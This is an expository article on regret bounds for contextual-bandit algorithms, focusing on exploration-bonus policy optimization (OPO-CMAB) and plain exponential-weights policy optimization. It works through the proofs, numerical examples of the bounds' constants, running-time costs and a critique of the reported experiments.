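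Foster and colleagues proposed a more refined algorithm, RegCB, in 2018. It used the oracle to compute a confidence interval for each action in the current context. It did well in experiments, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) explain in *Bypassing the Monster* that this happens because least squares over a general class guarantees a small error only on average over contexts, so the interval for a particular context need not shrink.

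### Counting hypothetical choices

Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds*, found a form of confidence bound that needs only the average guarantee. Their algorithm, UCCB, takes the action that minimizes

f̂ₜ(x, a) − βₜ / nₜ(x, a)

where nₜ(x, a) is the number of past rounds in which the algorithm would have chosen a if the context had been x. When a new context arrives, UCCB applies each of its earlier decision rules to it, in order, and counts the results. It can therefore compute the bonus for a context that it has never seen before.

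The count is useful because the oracle's error bound weights each pair of context and action by how often past policies would have chosen it. From this, Xu and Zeevi deduce that the error in the predicted value of any policy is at most

√(average over x of 1/nₜ(x, π(x))) × √(68·log(2|F|t³/δ))

A learner can't minimize this expression one context at a time, because the square root is taken over the whole average. So they replace it with a slightly larger bound, βₜ times the average of 1/nₜ, plus A·βₜ/t. Without the square root, each context has its own term, and the learner needs only the term for the current context.

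The sum of the bonuses also grows at the optimal rate. In any fixed context, an action's count rises by one each time the algorithm would choose that action. Apart from the factor βₜ, each action therefore contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯, and the A actions together contribute at most A·(1 + log(T/A)). Since βₜ is of order √(t·log|F|/A), apart from a factor of log t inside the root, the regret is of order √(A·T·log|F|), up to logarithmic factors.

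UCCB needs one regression per round. Over T rounds, it also has to choose an action up to T² times to apply its old rules. For a million rounds, that is a million regressions and up to 10¹² choices.

### Inverse gap weighting

The other successful design chooses actions at random, by a rule that Abe and Long introduced for linear problems in 1999. Let b be the action with the lowest predicted loss. Inverse gap weighting gives every other action the probability

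p(a) = 1 / (A + γ·(f̂(x, a) − f̂(x, b)))

and gives b whatever is left. When γ is 0 all actions are equally likely, and a larger γ favours b more strongly. An exponential rule of the same strength would instead make p(a) proportional to exp(−γ·f̂(x, a)). The two rules give very different results for three actions and γ = 50:

| Predicted loss | Inverse gap weighting | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
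| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 | 0.043 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Foster and Rakhlin used inverse gap weighting in an algorithm called SquareCB. They proved that in every round, whatever the true losses ℓ are,

expected regret ≤ 2A/γ + (γ/4) · Σₐ p(a)·(f̂(x, a) − ℓ(x, a))²

The term 2A/γ includes the cost of exploring. An action with a predicted gap of g has probability 1/(A + γ·g), so it adds less than 1/γ to the predicted regret. The greater danger is that the best action looks bad. Suppose the oracle overestimates its loss by e, so that the action has a predicted gap of g, and gets b right. Taking b then costs e − g. For any probability p of trying the best action,

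e ≤ (γ/4)·p·e² + 1/(γ·p)

Under inverse gap weighting, 1/(γ·p) equals A/γ + g, so subtracting g from both sides gives e − g ≤ (γ/4)·p·e² + A/γ. Apart from the small fixed amount A/γ, a mistake therefore adds to the learner's regret only to the extent that it also adds to the weighted squared error. If the best action is the one with a predicted loss of 0.6, 1/(γ·p) is 0.46 under inverse gap weighting but about ten million under exponential weights, which is too large for the same argument to give a useful bound.

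Summing the inequality over T rounds gives 2A·T/γ plus γ/4 times the total squared error. If that total is of order log|F|, setting γ to about √(A·T/log|F|) gives the optimal rate. SquareCB keeps the total this small by using an online regression oracle, which predicts each loss before the loss is revealed. The oracle must do well on any sequence of contexts and actions, including one that depends on its own earlier predictions, which is harder than fitting stored data. According to Simchi-Levi and Xu, the known online method for a general finite class takes time proportional to |F| in every round, the same problem EXP4 has.

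Simchi-Levi and Xu showed that ordinary least squares is enough. Their algorithm, FALCON, divides the run into epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, it fits one predictor to all past data and uses it for inverse gap weighting until the epoch ends. The parameter γ grows with the square root of the amount of data. A run of a million rounds takes about 20 epochs, or five if the learner knows T in advance and uses a different schedule.

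The past data come from earlier policies, while the regret depends on the current one. Inverse gap weighting resolves this mismatch because, in each epoch and for every policy π, the average over contexts of 1/p(π(x) | x) is at most A plus γ times the predicted regret of π. If a policy was predicted to do well in earlier epochs, its actions have therefore been tried often, so the new prediction of its value is accurate. Simchi-Levi and Xu argue by induction that the optimal policy never looks much worse than it is. The regret per round is then of order A/γ, and summing over rounds gives the optimal rate.

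Both algorithms tolerate small failures of realizability. If the best function in F is off by at most ε everywhere, the regret rises by an amount of order ε·√A·T. This increase is acceptable for ten actions but not when every possible text is an action.

Levy and Mansour argue that inverse gap weighting reacts sharply to changes in the predictor and so depends on a schedule with few policy changes, whereas policy optimization adjusts smoothly. The smoothness claim is plausible, but the proof for FALCON doesn't seem to need so few changes. Simchi-Levi and Xu say that calling the oracle more often does not affect their regret analysis, and that they use epochs to save computation.

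### How exponential weights can starve an action

The table above shows why policy optimization is harder to analyze. Suppose the same context arrives for 6,000 rounds, the predictions do not change, and the oracle's bound on the total weighted squared error is 10. Under inverse gap weighting, the action with a predicted loss of 0.6 accumulates a weight of about 260, so its prediction is off by at most 0.2. The favoured action's prediction of 0.2 is off by at most 0.05. The action with the higher predicted loss must therefore be worse.

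Under exponential weights, the same action ends up with a weight of about 0.00001, so the learner would probably never try it. Even if its true loss were 0, the learner would have no data to correct the prediction of 0.6. More rounds would hardly help, because the regression only gets data on the actions the learner chooses.

Policy optimization reaches such extreme probabilities through many small updates. Each round, it multiplies every action's probability by exp(−η × predicted loss) and renormalizes. If the predictions stay the same, the strength after t rounds is η·t. With η = 0.01, the strength reaches 50 after 5,000 rounds.

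Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, proved that starvation can make a closely related method fail. Boltzmann exploration is a rule for bandits without contexts that makes each action's probability proportional to exp(strength × average observed reward). In their example, which resembles the one where the greedy learner fails, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the better one gives 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and 0 otherwise. If the strength grows faster than 2·log t from the start, then with positive probability the better action gives 0 on its first trial and the learner never tries it again, so the expected regret is of order T. But even a learner that knows the true averages needs a strength of about (log t)/Δ to keep its regret logarithmic, which is more than 2·log t because Δ is below 1/2. A schedule that only increases the strength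 therefore either explores too long or risks abandoning the best action.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say the rule fails because it ignores how uncertain each average is. They add random noise to each average, with a scale that shrinks as that action is tried more often. The resulting algorithm has regret of order √(A·T)·log A and does not require knowing the gap.

The strength in policy optimization starts at zero and increases slowly, so the negative result does not directly apply. But until the proof by Attias and colleagues, starvation was a good reason to doubt that the plain exponential update could be optimal.

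### What policy optimization had already achieved

Theorists had proved good regret bounds for policy optimization in problems where actions affect later situations, which are more complicated than bandits. But those proofs required stronger assumptions about how the learner generalizes.

In tabular problems, the learner keeps separate statistics for each of a finite number S of states. Efroni, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, combined the exponential update with a bonus proportional to 1/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. For A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they proved regret of order S·H²·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors. If an adversary can change the losses between episodes, their bound grows like T^(2/3). Luo and colleagues improved this to √T in 2021 with a more refined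 bonus, according to the survey by Levy and Mansour. Lancewicki (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, matched that bound for a learner that observes only the total loss of each episode, much as a language model may receive a single score for a whole response.

These proofs rely on the algorithm visiting the same states repeatedly. When prompts almost never repeat, the visit count n(s, a) stays near zero and the bonus never shrinks. If each prompt counts as a state, Efroni and colleagues' bound for one-step episodes is of order S·√(A·T). With three actions and a million rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds once there are more than about 580 different prompts, even ignoring constant factors.

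In linear problems, rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features, so the learner can generalize to new states. Cai and colleagues published a √T bound in 2020 for a learner that sees the rewards of all actions, including those it didn't take. Levy and Mansour list bounds of T^(6/7) from 2023 and T^(4/5) from 2024 for harder versions of the problem. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, those bounds are about 139,000 and 63,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Sherman and colleagues obtained a √T bound in 2024 with a preliminary phase that explores without regard to reward, and Cassel and Rosenberg later obtained a similar bound without it.

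The linear proofs rely on the fact that data in enough different directions determine all d weights. The learner can therefore calculate how reliable its prediction is for any new context and set a bonus accordingly. A general class lacks this property, and the oracle guarantees accuracy only on average over contexts, which is also why RegCB failed.

UCCB and FALCON had overcome this obstacle by 2020, but their proofs did not apply directly to policy optimization. FALCON's analysis of inverse gap weighting requires the inverse of an action's probability to grow only linearly with the gap predicted by the current regression, but a policy built from exponential updates also depends on every earlier regression. UCCB counts how many past policies would have chosen an action, which works because each of its policies picks a single action. Policy optimization assigns probabilities to actions, so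 in 2026 Levy and Mansour adapted UCCB's method by adding up the probabilities that past policies would have given an action.

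## How does an exploration bonus give policy optimization the optimal rate?

OPO-CMAB, the algorithm of Levy and Mansour, keeps the exponential update but subtracts a bonus from the predicted loss of each action to which earlier policies gave low probability. This prevents an action from becoming rare before the oracle can correct its prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most √(A·T·log(|F|/δ)), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof is fairly short, but its constants are so large that the bound exceeds the number of rounds even with a million rounds and ten actions.

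Levy and Mansour announced this bound in 2025 in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The full paper, with the same bound, dates from February 2026, and they presented it that year at ICML, another machine-learning conference.

### One round of the algorithm

OPO-CMAB starts with an arbitrary predictor f̂₁ from F and a policy π₁ that is uniform in every context. In round t, it takes four steps.

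1. It observes the context xₜ.
2. It works out its current policy for xₜ by replaying all earlier updates on that context, as described below.
3. It samples an action from πₜ(· | xₜ) and observes the loss.
4. It fits a new predictor f̂ₜ₊₁ to the data from rounds 1 to t by least squares.

The replay in step 2 runs through k = 1, 2, …, t − 1. For each k, the algorithm first adds up the probabilities that the policies before πₖ gave to each action:

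Nₖ(x, a) = π₁(a | x) + π₂(a | x) + ⋯ + πₖ₋₁(a | x)

This count determines the bonus:

bₖ(x, a) = min{1, (β/2) / (1 + Nₖ(x, a))}

The algorithm subtracts the bonus from the predicted loss and replaces any negative result with 0. The result is the adjusted loss:

ℓ̂ₖ(x, a) = max{0, f̂ₖ(x, a) − bₖ(x, a)}

Finally, it multiplies each probability πₖ(a | x) by exp(−η·ℓ̂ₖ(x, a)) and renormalizes to get πₖ₊₁.

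This is the plain exponential update except for the bonus, the cut-off at zero and a delay of one round. The predictor f̂ₜ is ready before round t, but the algorithm first uses it to compute πₜ₊₁. The delay fits the proof, which compares each policy πₖ with an adjusted loss that the algorithm did not use to choose πₖ.

### Counting plays that never happened

The count Nₖ(x, a) is the average number of times the learner would have taken action a if the context x had appeared in every earlier round. It is the count from UCCB, with probabilities in place of single choices. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite at the start, so the algorithm doesn't have to begin by trying each action once, as UCCB does.

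Suppose that in round 1,001, a user asks for the capital of Canada, which no one has asked before. The learner applies its 1,000 earlier policies to the new prompt. Say that the first 300 treat three responses as equally likely, and the other 700 give "Ottawa" a probability of 0.9, "Toronto" 0.04 and "I am not sure" 0.06. With β = 100, the latest predictions lead to the following adjusted losses:

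| Response | Count | Bonus | Predicted loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa" | 730 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| "Toronto" | 128 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| "I am not sure" | 142 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

With η = 0.1, the next update lowers the probability of "Toronto" from 0.0400 to 0.0382. Without the bonus, it would fall to 0.0371. The difference is small in one round but accumulates over rounds.

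The count is useful even for a prompt that has never appeared, because it is the sum of the weights on that prompt's squared errors in the oracle's guarantee.

The bonus also prevents the starvation that exponential weights can cause. While an action's count is at most β/2 − 1, its bonus is 1. No predicted loss exceeds 1, so the action's adjusted loss is 0, the lowest possible value. Its probability therefore can't fall relative to any other action's, and it stays at least 1/A. If the action's predicted loss stays at 0.6, this guarantee lasts longer, until the bonus drops below 0.6.

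### Splitting the regret

Following the 2020 analysis of tabular problems by Shani, Efroni and colleagues, Levy and Mansour split the regret into three parts. In each round, the regret is the true loss of the learner's policy minus the true loss of the best policy. Adding and subtracting the adjusted losses of both policies gives

- the *learner error*, which is the true loss of the learner's policy minus its adjusted loss;
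- the *update regret*, which is the adjusted loss of the learner's policy minus that of the best policy;
- the *benchmark error*, which is the adjusted loss of the best policy minus its true loss.

The learner error and the benchmark error depend on how far the predictions are from the truth, and the same inequality controls both. Let e be the error f̂ₖ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a), and let n = 1 + Nₖ(x, a). The geometric mean of two non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean (the AM-GM inequality), so

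|e| = √((β/n) × (n·e²/β)) ≤ β/(2n) + n·e²/(2β)

The term β/(2n) is the bonus before the cap. When the cap applies, the bonus is 1 and |e| cannot exceed it. In both cases,

|e| ≤ bₖ + n·e²/(2β)

So the bonus covers an error unless the error is large and the action has a high count. In that case, n·e² is also large. For "Toronto" in the table, the bonus is 0.39, which covers an error of 0.2. An error of 0.6 exceeds the bonus by 0.21, which is less than the 0.23 from n·e²/(2β).

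The oracle limits how often the second case can happen. Levy and Mansour use a lemma that Xu and Zeevi had proved for any contextual-bandit algorithm. Write L for log(4|F|T³/δ). In every round k, with high probability,

average over x of Σₐ Nₖ(x, a)·(f̂ₖ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a))² ≤ 68·L

This is the usual oracle guarantee with the order of the sums exchanged. It totals the weight that all past policies gave to each action, rather than going through the policies one at a time.

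### Bounding the three parts

The adjusted loss is at least f̂ₖ − bₖ, so it falls below the true loss by at most |e| + bₖ. The inequality above bounds this gap by 2bₖ + n·e²/(2β). The learner error is therefore at most a sum of squared errors plus twice the learner's expected bonuses.

To bound the bonuses, fix a context and an action. In round k, the action adds at most

(β/2) · πₖ(a | x) / (1 + Nₖ(x, a))

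The count rises by exactly the numerator, πₖ(a | x), after round k, so the sum over rounds grows only logarithmically, as in UCCB. Levy and Mansour bound this sum for each action by 2·log(T + 1), before multiplying by β/2. With A actions, the expected bonuses therefore total at most β·A·log(T + 1), whatever policies the learner uses.

To bound the squared errors, the proof replaces the current probability πₖ(a | x) with 1 wherever it multiplies the count. The oracle's guarantee then applies directly, and the squared errors contribute at most T·(1 + 68·L)/(2β) over the whole run.

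The learner needs the bonus to control the benchmark error. On the best action, the adjusted loss is either 0, which is never above the true loss, or f̂ₖ − bₖ. In the second case, it exceeds the true loss by at most |e| − bₖ, and the inequality bounds this by n·e²/(2β), where the bonus has cancelled out. Over all rounds, the benchmark error is therefore at most T·(1 + 68·L)/(2β) again, however rarely the learner tries the best action. Without the bonus, the error on an action with a low count could be close to 1 in every round despite the oracle's guarantee.

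The update regret doesn't depend on the accuracy of the predictions at all. Fix a context and let a* be its best action. For adjusted losses between 0 and 1, the exponential update satisfies

log πₖ₊₁(a*) − log πₖ(a*) ≥ η·(average adjusted loss under πₖ − adjusted loss of a*) − η²/2

So whenever the policy does noticeably worse than a* on the adjusted losses, the probability of a* rises. It starts at 1/A and can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most log A in total. Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives

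update regret ≤ (log A)/η + η·T/2

which equals √(2·T·log A) when η = √(2·log A/T). Researchers know this as the standard analysis of online mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes the exponential update. It holds separately in every context, including contexts that never appear.

Only β is left to choose. A large β makes the bonuses expensive, and a small β does the same for the squared errors. Levy and Mansour set

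β = √(34·T·L/A)

The squared errors then contribute about β·A to the learner error and the same to the benchmark error. Since β·A equals √(34·A·T·L), every term except the update regret is of order √(A·T·log(|F|/δ)), up to logarithmic factors, and the update regret is smaller. These bounds average over contexts, and switching to the contexts that actually arrive adds at most 2·√(2·T·log(4/δ)), with high probability.

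The proof depends little on the exponential update, because the bounds on the learner error and the benchmark error hold for any sequence of policies that depends only on the past. If the learner instead took the action with the lowest adjusted loss ℓ̂ₖ in each round, the update regret would be zero or negative, and the algorithm would be much like UCCB. The exploration comes from the bonus, and updating gradually adds at most √(2·T·log A) to the regret bound. The theorem therefore shows that policy optimization can achieve the optimal rate, but it doesn't show that gradual updates are better.

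### The size of the bound

Take a million rounds, ten actions, a million functions in F and δ = 0.05. Then L is about 59.6 and β is about 14,240. An action's bonus stays at its cap until its count passes about 7,100. The parts of the bound are as follows:

| Part of the bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learner error, from bonuses | 2·β·A·log(T + 1) | 3,935,000 |
| Learner error, from squared errors | T·(1 + 68·L)/(2β) | 142,000 |
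| Update regret | √(2·T·log A) | 2,100 |
| Benchmark error | T·(1 + 68·L)/(2β) | 142,000 |
| Chance variation in the contexts | 2·√(2·T·log(4/δ)) | 5,900 |

The bound on the learner error alone is about 4.08 million, far more than the number of rounds, so the theorem gives no information about a run of this length. With the same A, |F| and δ, the total bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 32 million rounds. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 per round would take about 6.5 billion rounds.

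The bound for UCCB has the same problem. It comes to about 2.5 million in this example, even though Xu and Zeevi listed much smaller constants as one of UCCB's advantages over FALCON. Levy and Mansour's theorem describes how fast regret grows, but it is little help in predicting how much reward a learner would lose in practice.

Two refinements tighten these numbers. The bound on the bonuses ignores the cap of 1 and treats each action as if it could take up all T rounds. Using the cap and the fact that the action counts add up to T limits the expected bonuses to about 259,000 instead of nearly two million, and lowers the total to about 810,000. Attias and colleagues also proved a sharper guarantee for least squares, with 24·log(|F|/δ) in place of 68·log(4|F|T³/δ). At the same overall failure probability of δ/4, the new term becomes 24·log(4|F|/δ). In the example, this reduces the limit on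 the weighted squared errors from about 4,060 to 440, and choosing β to match would lower the total to roughly 320,000. Neither refinement appears in Levy and Mansour's paper, and even the lower total allows an average regret of 0.32 per round.

The algorithm itself is also slow to start with the prescribed β. At first, every bonus is at its cap and every adjusted loss is 0, so the exponential update changes nothing. The definitions imply that the policy stays exactly uniform in every context for about A·β/2 rounds, which is the first 71,000 rounds in the example.

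Accurate predictions would not shorten this phase. Suppose the predictor were exactly right from the start, with a loss of 0.1 for the best action and 0.6 for the other nine. The adjusted losses would all remain 0 until the bonus fell below 0.6, which takes about 119,000 rounds. Choosing uniformly adds 0.45 to the regret per round, so the learner's regret would reach about 53,000 before it made its first adjustment. By comparison, the rate √(A·T·log|F|), without a constant, is about 11,800.

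The uniform phase lasts A·β/2 rounds, which is of order √(A·T·L), so it does not worsen the rate. But it grows with the number of actions, and with about 2,000 actions the learner would choose at random for the entire million rounds.

### Why the running time grows like T²

In round t, OPO-CMAB computes its policy for the current context by running that context through t − 1 stored predictors, one after another. It has to do this because the context is usually new. With a small, fixed set of contexts, a learner could instead store the current policy for each one and update it after every round. Over a million rounds, OPO-CMAB replays about 5 × 10¹¹ updates. With ten actions, this takes about 5 × 10¹² predictions, in addition to a million regressions.

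For a linear class, the plain exponential update could add up the weights of all past predictors, because a sum of linear functions is linear. The bonus makes this shortcut difficult because each adjusted loss depends on the probabilities from all earlier steps, so the learner has to compute those steps first. It also has to keep every past predictor in memory.

In a summary for the ICML conference, Levy and Mansour describe their method as "efficient to run". This is true in the sense common in theory, which requires polynomial running time and an efficient oracle, but it would be a poor description for someone planning a long training run. Attias and colleagues say that the computation needed to reconstruct past probabilities can become prohibitive, and they prove the same rate for a version that updates in a few batches. Levy and Mansour suggest batching, or looking back at only part of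 the history, as future work.

### The experiments

Levy and Mansour tested OPO-CMAB on 18 small datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They used Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine-learning library whose benchmark suite includes 515 OpenML datasets. Each example's features served as the context, and the possible labels were the actions. The learner incurred a loss of 0 for choosing the correct label and 1 for any other, and it saw only the loss for the label it chose.

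They compared OPO-CMAB with four other bandit algorithms (SquareCB, FastCB, RegCB and AdaCB) and used a supervised learner as a reference point. FastCB belongs to the same family as SquareCB. AdaCB discards actions using confidence bounds like RegCB's, then applies inverse gap weighting to the rest. For each algorithm and dataset, they ran every combination of settings once, then ran the one with the lowest average loss on ten random orderings of the same dataset.

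No algorithm was clearly the best. AdaCB, FastCB, RegCB and OPO-CMAB each did best relative to the supervised learner on four datasets, and SquareCB did best on two. Picking the winners at random would give each algorithm 3.6 wins on average. Levy and Mansour plot the learning curves for three datasets. OPO-CMAB was the best bandit algorithm on one and second to FastCB on another, and on the third it had a slightly higher loss than all the others. They conclude that their algorithm is competitive, which seems fair, although tests this small could easily miss a real difference.

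Tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret. Levy and Mansour tried 180 combinations of settings for OPO-CMAB and 60 for FastCB, and chose the settings on the same examples they later used for the comparison. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will happen to suit a dataset.

The version they tested also differs a good deal from the one in the theorem. It replaces the constant β with

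βₖ = γ·√(k/A)

where γ is a setting that they tuned. This removes the need to know T in advance or to calculate log|F|, which is infinite for the linear predictors in the experiments. They note that one can prove the optimal rate for a bonus scale that grows in this way, as Xu and Zeevi did for UCCB. But the theorem's β corresponds to γ = √(34·L), which is about 45 in the million-round example. Even with only two functions in F and 100 rounds, it would be about 25. The largest value of γ in the experiments was 1, so the bonuses were far smaller than the theory prescribes.

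The learning rate differs even more. The theorem sets η to about √(2·log A/T), which is 0.12 for two actions and 100 rounds. Levy and Mansour tried values from 0.01 to 100 and selected 100 on at least eight of the 18 datasets. At η = 100, a difference of 0.05 between two actions' adjusted losses changes the ratio of the actions' probabilities by a factor of about 150 in one update. On those datasets, OPO-CMAB was close to a greedy algorithm with a small bonus, so its performance there is little evidence of how well gradual policy updates work.

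The oracle also differed. Vowpal Wabbit's oracle is online, as SquareCB requires, so it adjusts its predictor slightly after each example instead of refitting it to all past data. Levy and Mansour also allowed a logistic loss in place of least squares because it often suits classification better.

The replay limited the scale of the tests. Levy and Mansour stored the predictor's weights after every round, and the experiments needed about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The runs took about 48 hours in total on 40 to 100 processor cores. They mention the success of policy optimization in fine-tuning language models as a motivation, but they did not train a language model.

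## Can policy optimization reach that rate without a bonus?

The plain exponential update reaches the optimal rate without an exploration bonus if the learning rate is small enough, as Attias and colleagues proved in September 2026. Probabilities then change so slowly that the learner tries every action many times before it can abandon any of them, and the results of those early trials stay in the regression data for the rest of the run. But the constants in the bound are even larger than OPO-CMAB's, and Attias and colleagues found that a version with a bonus did better in their experiments.

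### The algorithm

Vanilla policy optimization, as they call it, starts with a uniform policy in every context. In round t, it samples an action from πₜ(· | xₜ), refits the predictor f̂ₜ to all the data so far and applies the exponential update with f̂ₜ as it stands. After t rounds, an action's probability in context x is therefore proportional to

exp(−η·(f̂₁(x, a) + f̂₂(x, a) + ⋯ + f̂ₜ(x, a)))

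The algorithm also does not use importance weighting, a common way to make exponential updates work when the learner sees only one loss per round. Importance weighting divides the observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it. This makes the estimate correct on average for every action, but a loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.001 becomes 1,000.

The theorem assumes realizability, contexts and losses drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and a bound Q, known in advance, on the regression oracle's total weighted squared error. The learning rate is

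η = √((1 + log(A·T)) / (A·T·(1 + Q)))

which does not depend on the gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of order

√(A·T·(1 + Q))·(1 + log(A·T))^(3/2) + √(T·log(2/δ))

For a finite class, least squares satisfies the assumption with Q = 24·log(2|F|/δ), so the regret has the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

### What keeps a bad action alive

The first step of the proof is to determine, for a single context, how an inferior action could still have a noticeable probability late in the run. This also covers the case where the best action loses nearly all its probability, because some inferior action would have to gain what it lost.

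Let a be an inferior action with gap Δ and let a* be the best action. Write eₛ(a) for the prediction error f̂ₛ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a), and let Dₜ be the sum of eₛ(a) − eₛ(a*) over the first t rounds. Dₜ is the accumulated error in the predicted gap between the two actions. The formula for the policy gives

πₜ₊₁(a | x) / πₜ₊₁(a* | x) = exp(−η·(t·Δ + Dₜ))

If the predictions were exact, Dₜ would be zero and the probability of action a would drop below 1/(A·T) within log(A·T)/(η·Δ) rounds. Suppose it is still above this level after t ≥ 4·(1 + log(A·T))/(η·Δ) rounds. Then Dₜ must be at most −¾·t·Δ, which means that the predictors underestimated the gap by at least three quarters of its size on average over those t rounds.

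The next step is to show that such a large accumulated error would be visible to the oracle. Let π̄ₛ be the average of the first s policies, and define the cumulative squared error in this context as

Sₜ(x) = Σₛ Σ_b π̄ₛ(b | x)·eₛ(b)²

where s runs from 1 to t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Dₜ² ≤ Sₜ(x) × Σₛ (1/π̄ₛ(a | x) + 1/π̄ₛ(a* | x))

So a large Dₜ requires a large Sₜ(x), unless past policies gave one of the two actions very little probability on average. The rest of the argument rules out that exception.

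### How slow updates explore

Predicted losses lie between 0 and 1, so a single update cannot change the ratio of two probabilities by more than a factor of exp(η). Every action therefore keeps a probability of at least 1/(e·A) for the first 1/η rounds, however bad the predictions are, which provides a form of exploration without a bonus.

For small gaps, the proof needs this to last longer, about 1/(η·Δ) rounds, which requires reasonably good predictions. Attias and colleagues show that if Sₜ(x) is below Δ/(256·A·η), both a and a* keep a probability of at least e⁻²/A, or about 0.135/A, throughout that period. Because good predictions and exploration depend on each other, they use induction over rounds to avoid circular reasoning. Bounds on the probabilities up to round r limit the accumulated error, which limits how far the policy can have moved, and this gives the bounds for round r + 1.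 The induction has to cover all actions at once because they share the sum that renormalizes the probabilities.

By the end of that period, each of the two actions has accumulated a total weight of at least about 0.135/(A·η·Δ). Its current probability may then shrink exponentially, but its average probability over the first s rounds falls only like 1/s, because the early rounds remain in the average. The sum of inverse averages in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is therefore at most 32·A·η·Δ·t² late in the run. Combined with the assumed limit on Sₜ(x), this gives

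|Dₜ| < √(Δ/(256·A·η) × 32·A·η·Δ·t²) ≈ 0.35·t·Δ

A bad action could survive only if the error were at least 0.75·t·Δ, which is a contradiction. So late in the run, the action either has probability below 1/(A·T) or has a gap of at most 256·A·η·Sₜ(x).

The earlier example of starvation shows the effect of the slow start. Exponential weights of strength 50 gave the action with a predicted loss of 0.6 almost no weight in 6,000 rounds. If the learner instead builds up to a strength of 60 by gradual updates with η = 0.01, that action accumulates a weight of about 113, nearly all of it in the first 1,000 rounds. The oracle's error bound of 10 then limits the error in the action's predicted loss to 0.3, so its true loss is at least 0.3. The action with a predicted loss of 0.2 must have a true loss below 0.25, so the learner is right to abandon the other one.

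### From errors to regret

To turn this into a regret bound for the context, Attias and colleagues compare each gap with the threshold 256·A·η·S(x), where S(x) is the cumulative squared error over all T rounds. Actions with gaps below the threshold add at most that much regret per round, or 256·A·η·T·S(x) in total.

An action with a larger gap Δ can keep a noticeable probability only in its early rounds, when t − 1 is at most 4·(1 + log(A·T))/(η·Δ). Any such action that still has a noticeable probability in round t therefore has a gap of at most 4·(1 + log(A·T))/(η·(t − 1)). The probabilities in a round add up to 1, so these actions add at most this much regret in that round, however many there are. Summing over rounds gives about 4·(1 + log(A·T))·log T/η. After its early rounds, each of these actions has a probability below 1/(A·T), so together they add at most 1 more to the regret over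 the entire run.

The regret in context x is therefore at most of order

A·η·T·S(x) + log²(A·T)/η

A larger learning rate shortens the early period but makes the policy more sensitive to errors.

The oracle's guarantee, which holds only on average over contexts, is enough here because the bound is linear in S(x). In round t, the average of the squared error over contexts is at most Q/t, so the average of S(x) is at most Q·(1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/T), or about Q·log T. The bound becomes

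A·η·T·Q·log T + log²(A·T)/η

The two terms are equal when η is log(A·T)/√(A·T·Q·log T), which has the same order as the theorem's learning rate. Each term is then of order √(A·T·Q) times logarithmic factors.

With a million rounds, ten actions, a million functions and δ = 0.05, as in the example for OPO-CMAB, Q is about 420 and η is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The full bound has a leading constant of 512 and comes to about 2.4 billion, more than 2,000 times the number of rounds. It falls below the number of rounds only when T exceeds about 46 trillion. Choosing η to fit the separate constants in the proof would reduce the bound to about 250 million, which is still useless for a run of this length.

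The algorithm itself should do much better than that. In the ten-action example with exact predictions, its regret would be (log A)/η, or about 36,000, whereas OPO-CMAB loses about 53,000 before its first adjustment. So the huge constant seems to come mostly from the proof, although this calculation doesn't cover the case where the predictions are wrong.

The unbatched algorithm also takes a lot of computation. It avoids OPO-CMAB's step-by-step replay, but for a general class it still has to evaluate every stored predictor on each new context, which takes as many predictions as OPO-CMAB needs. The evaluations don't depend on one another, so they could run in parallel.

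### Sampled rewards and fitted predictors

The softmax policy gradient also changes its policy gradually and has no bonus, yet Lattimore proved that its regret can be linear in T. The results are compatible because the two methods use feedback differently.

The policy gradient updates the scores using one sampled reward, then discards that reward. In Lattimore's example, when one good action gets ahead by luck, the learner samples it more often, which puts it further ahead. The exponential update changes the score of action a by −η·f̂ₜ(x, a), which does not contain the action's probability, so a lead doesn't reinforce itself. The predictor also averages out the noise in all the rewards collected so far.

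A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much this helps when two good actions are nearly tied and there are no contexts. While all A actions have similar probabilities, each has been tried about s/A times after s rounds, so the error in its average loss is of order √(A/s). Over t rounds, these errors shift the logarithm of the two actions' probability ratio by at most about η·√(A·t). The true gap Δ between their average losses shifts it by η·Δ·t, which is larger once t exceeds about A/Δ². By then, noise has shifted the logarithm by only about η·A/Δ. If η is about 1/√(A·T), this shift is √(A/T)/Δ, or 0.03 for ten actions, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1. Noise can determine which action the method favors only when Δ is below about √(A/T), and then choosing the wrong action in every round adds at most √(A·T) to the regret.

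The difference is also large for an action that has become rare. In the earlier two-action example with a gap of 0.8, the exact policy gradient took about 6,300 rounds to raise the better action's probability from 0.001 to one half. An exponential update with correct predictions and the same learning rate takes 86 rounds. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses the term "self-trapping" for the policy gradient's slowness near a policy that almost always takes one inferior action. When the learner samples an action that does worse than the policy's average, the update lowers that action's score and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the dominant action gains most. The paper's remedy keeps the gradient but weights each term by how much better than average the sampled action did and how unlikely it was.

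Without realizability, a fitted predictor can make the same error in every round, and the exponential update will keep relying on those wrong predictions. The sampled gradient, by contrast, is correct on average whatever the true reward function is.

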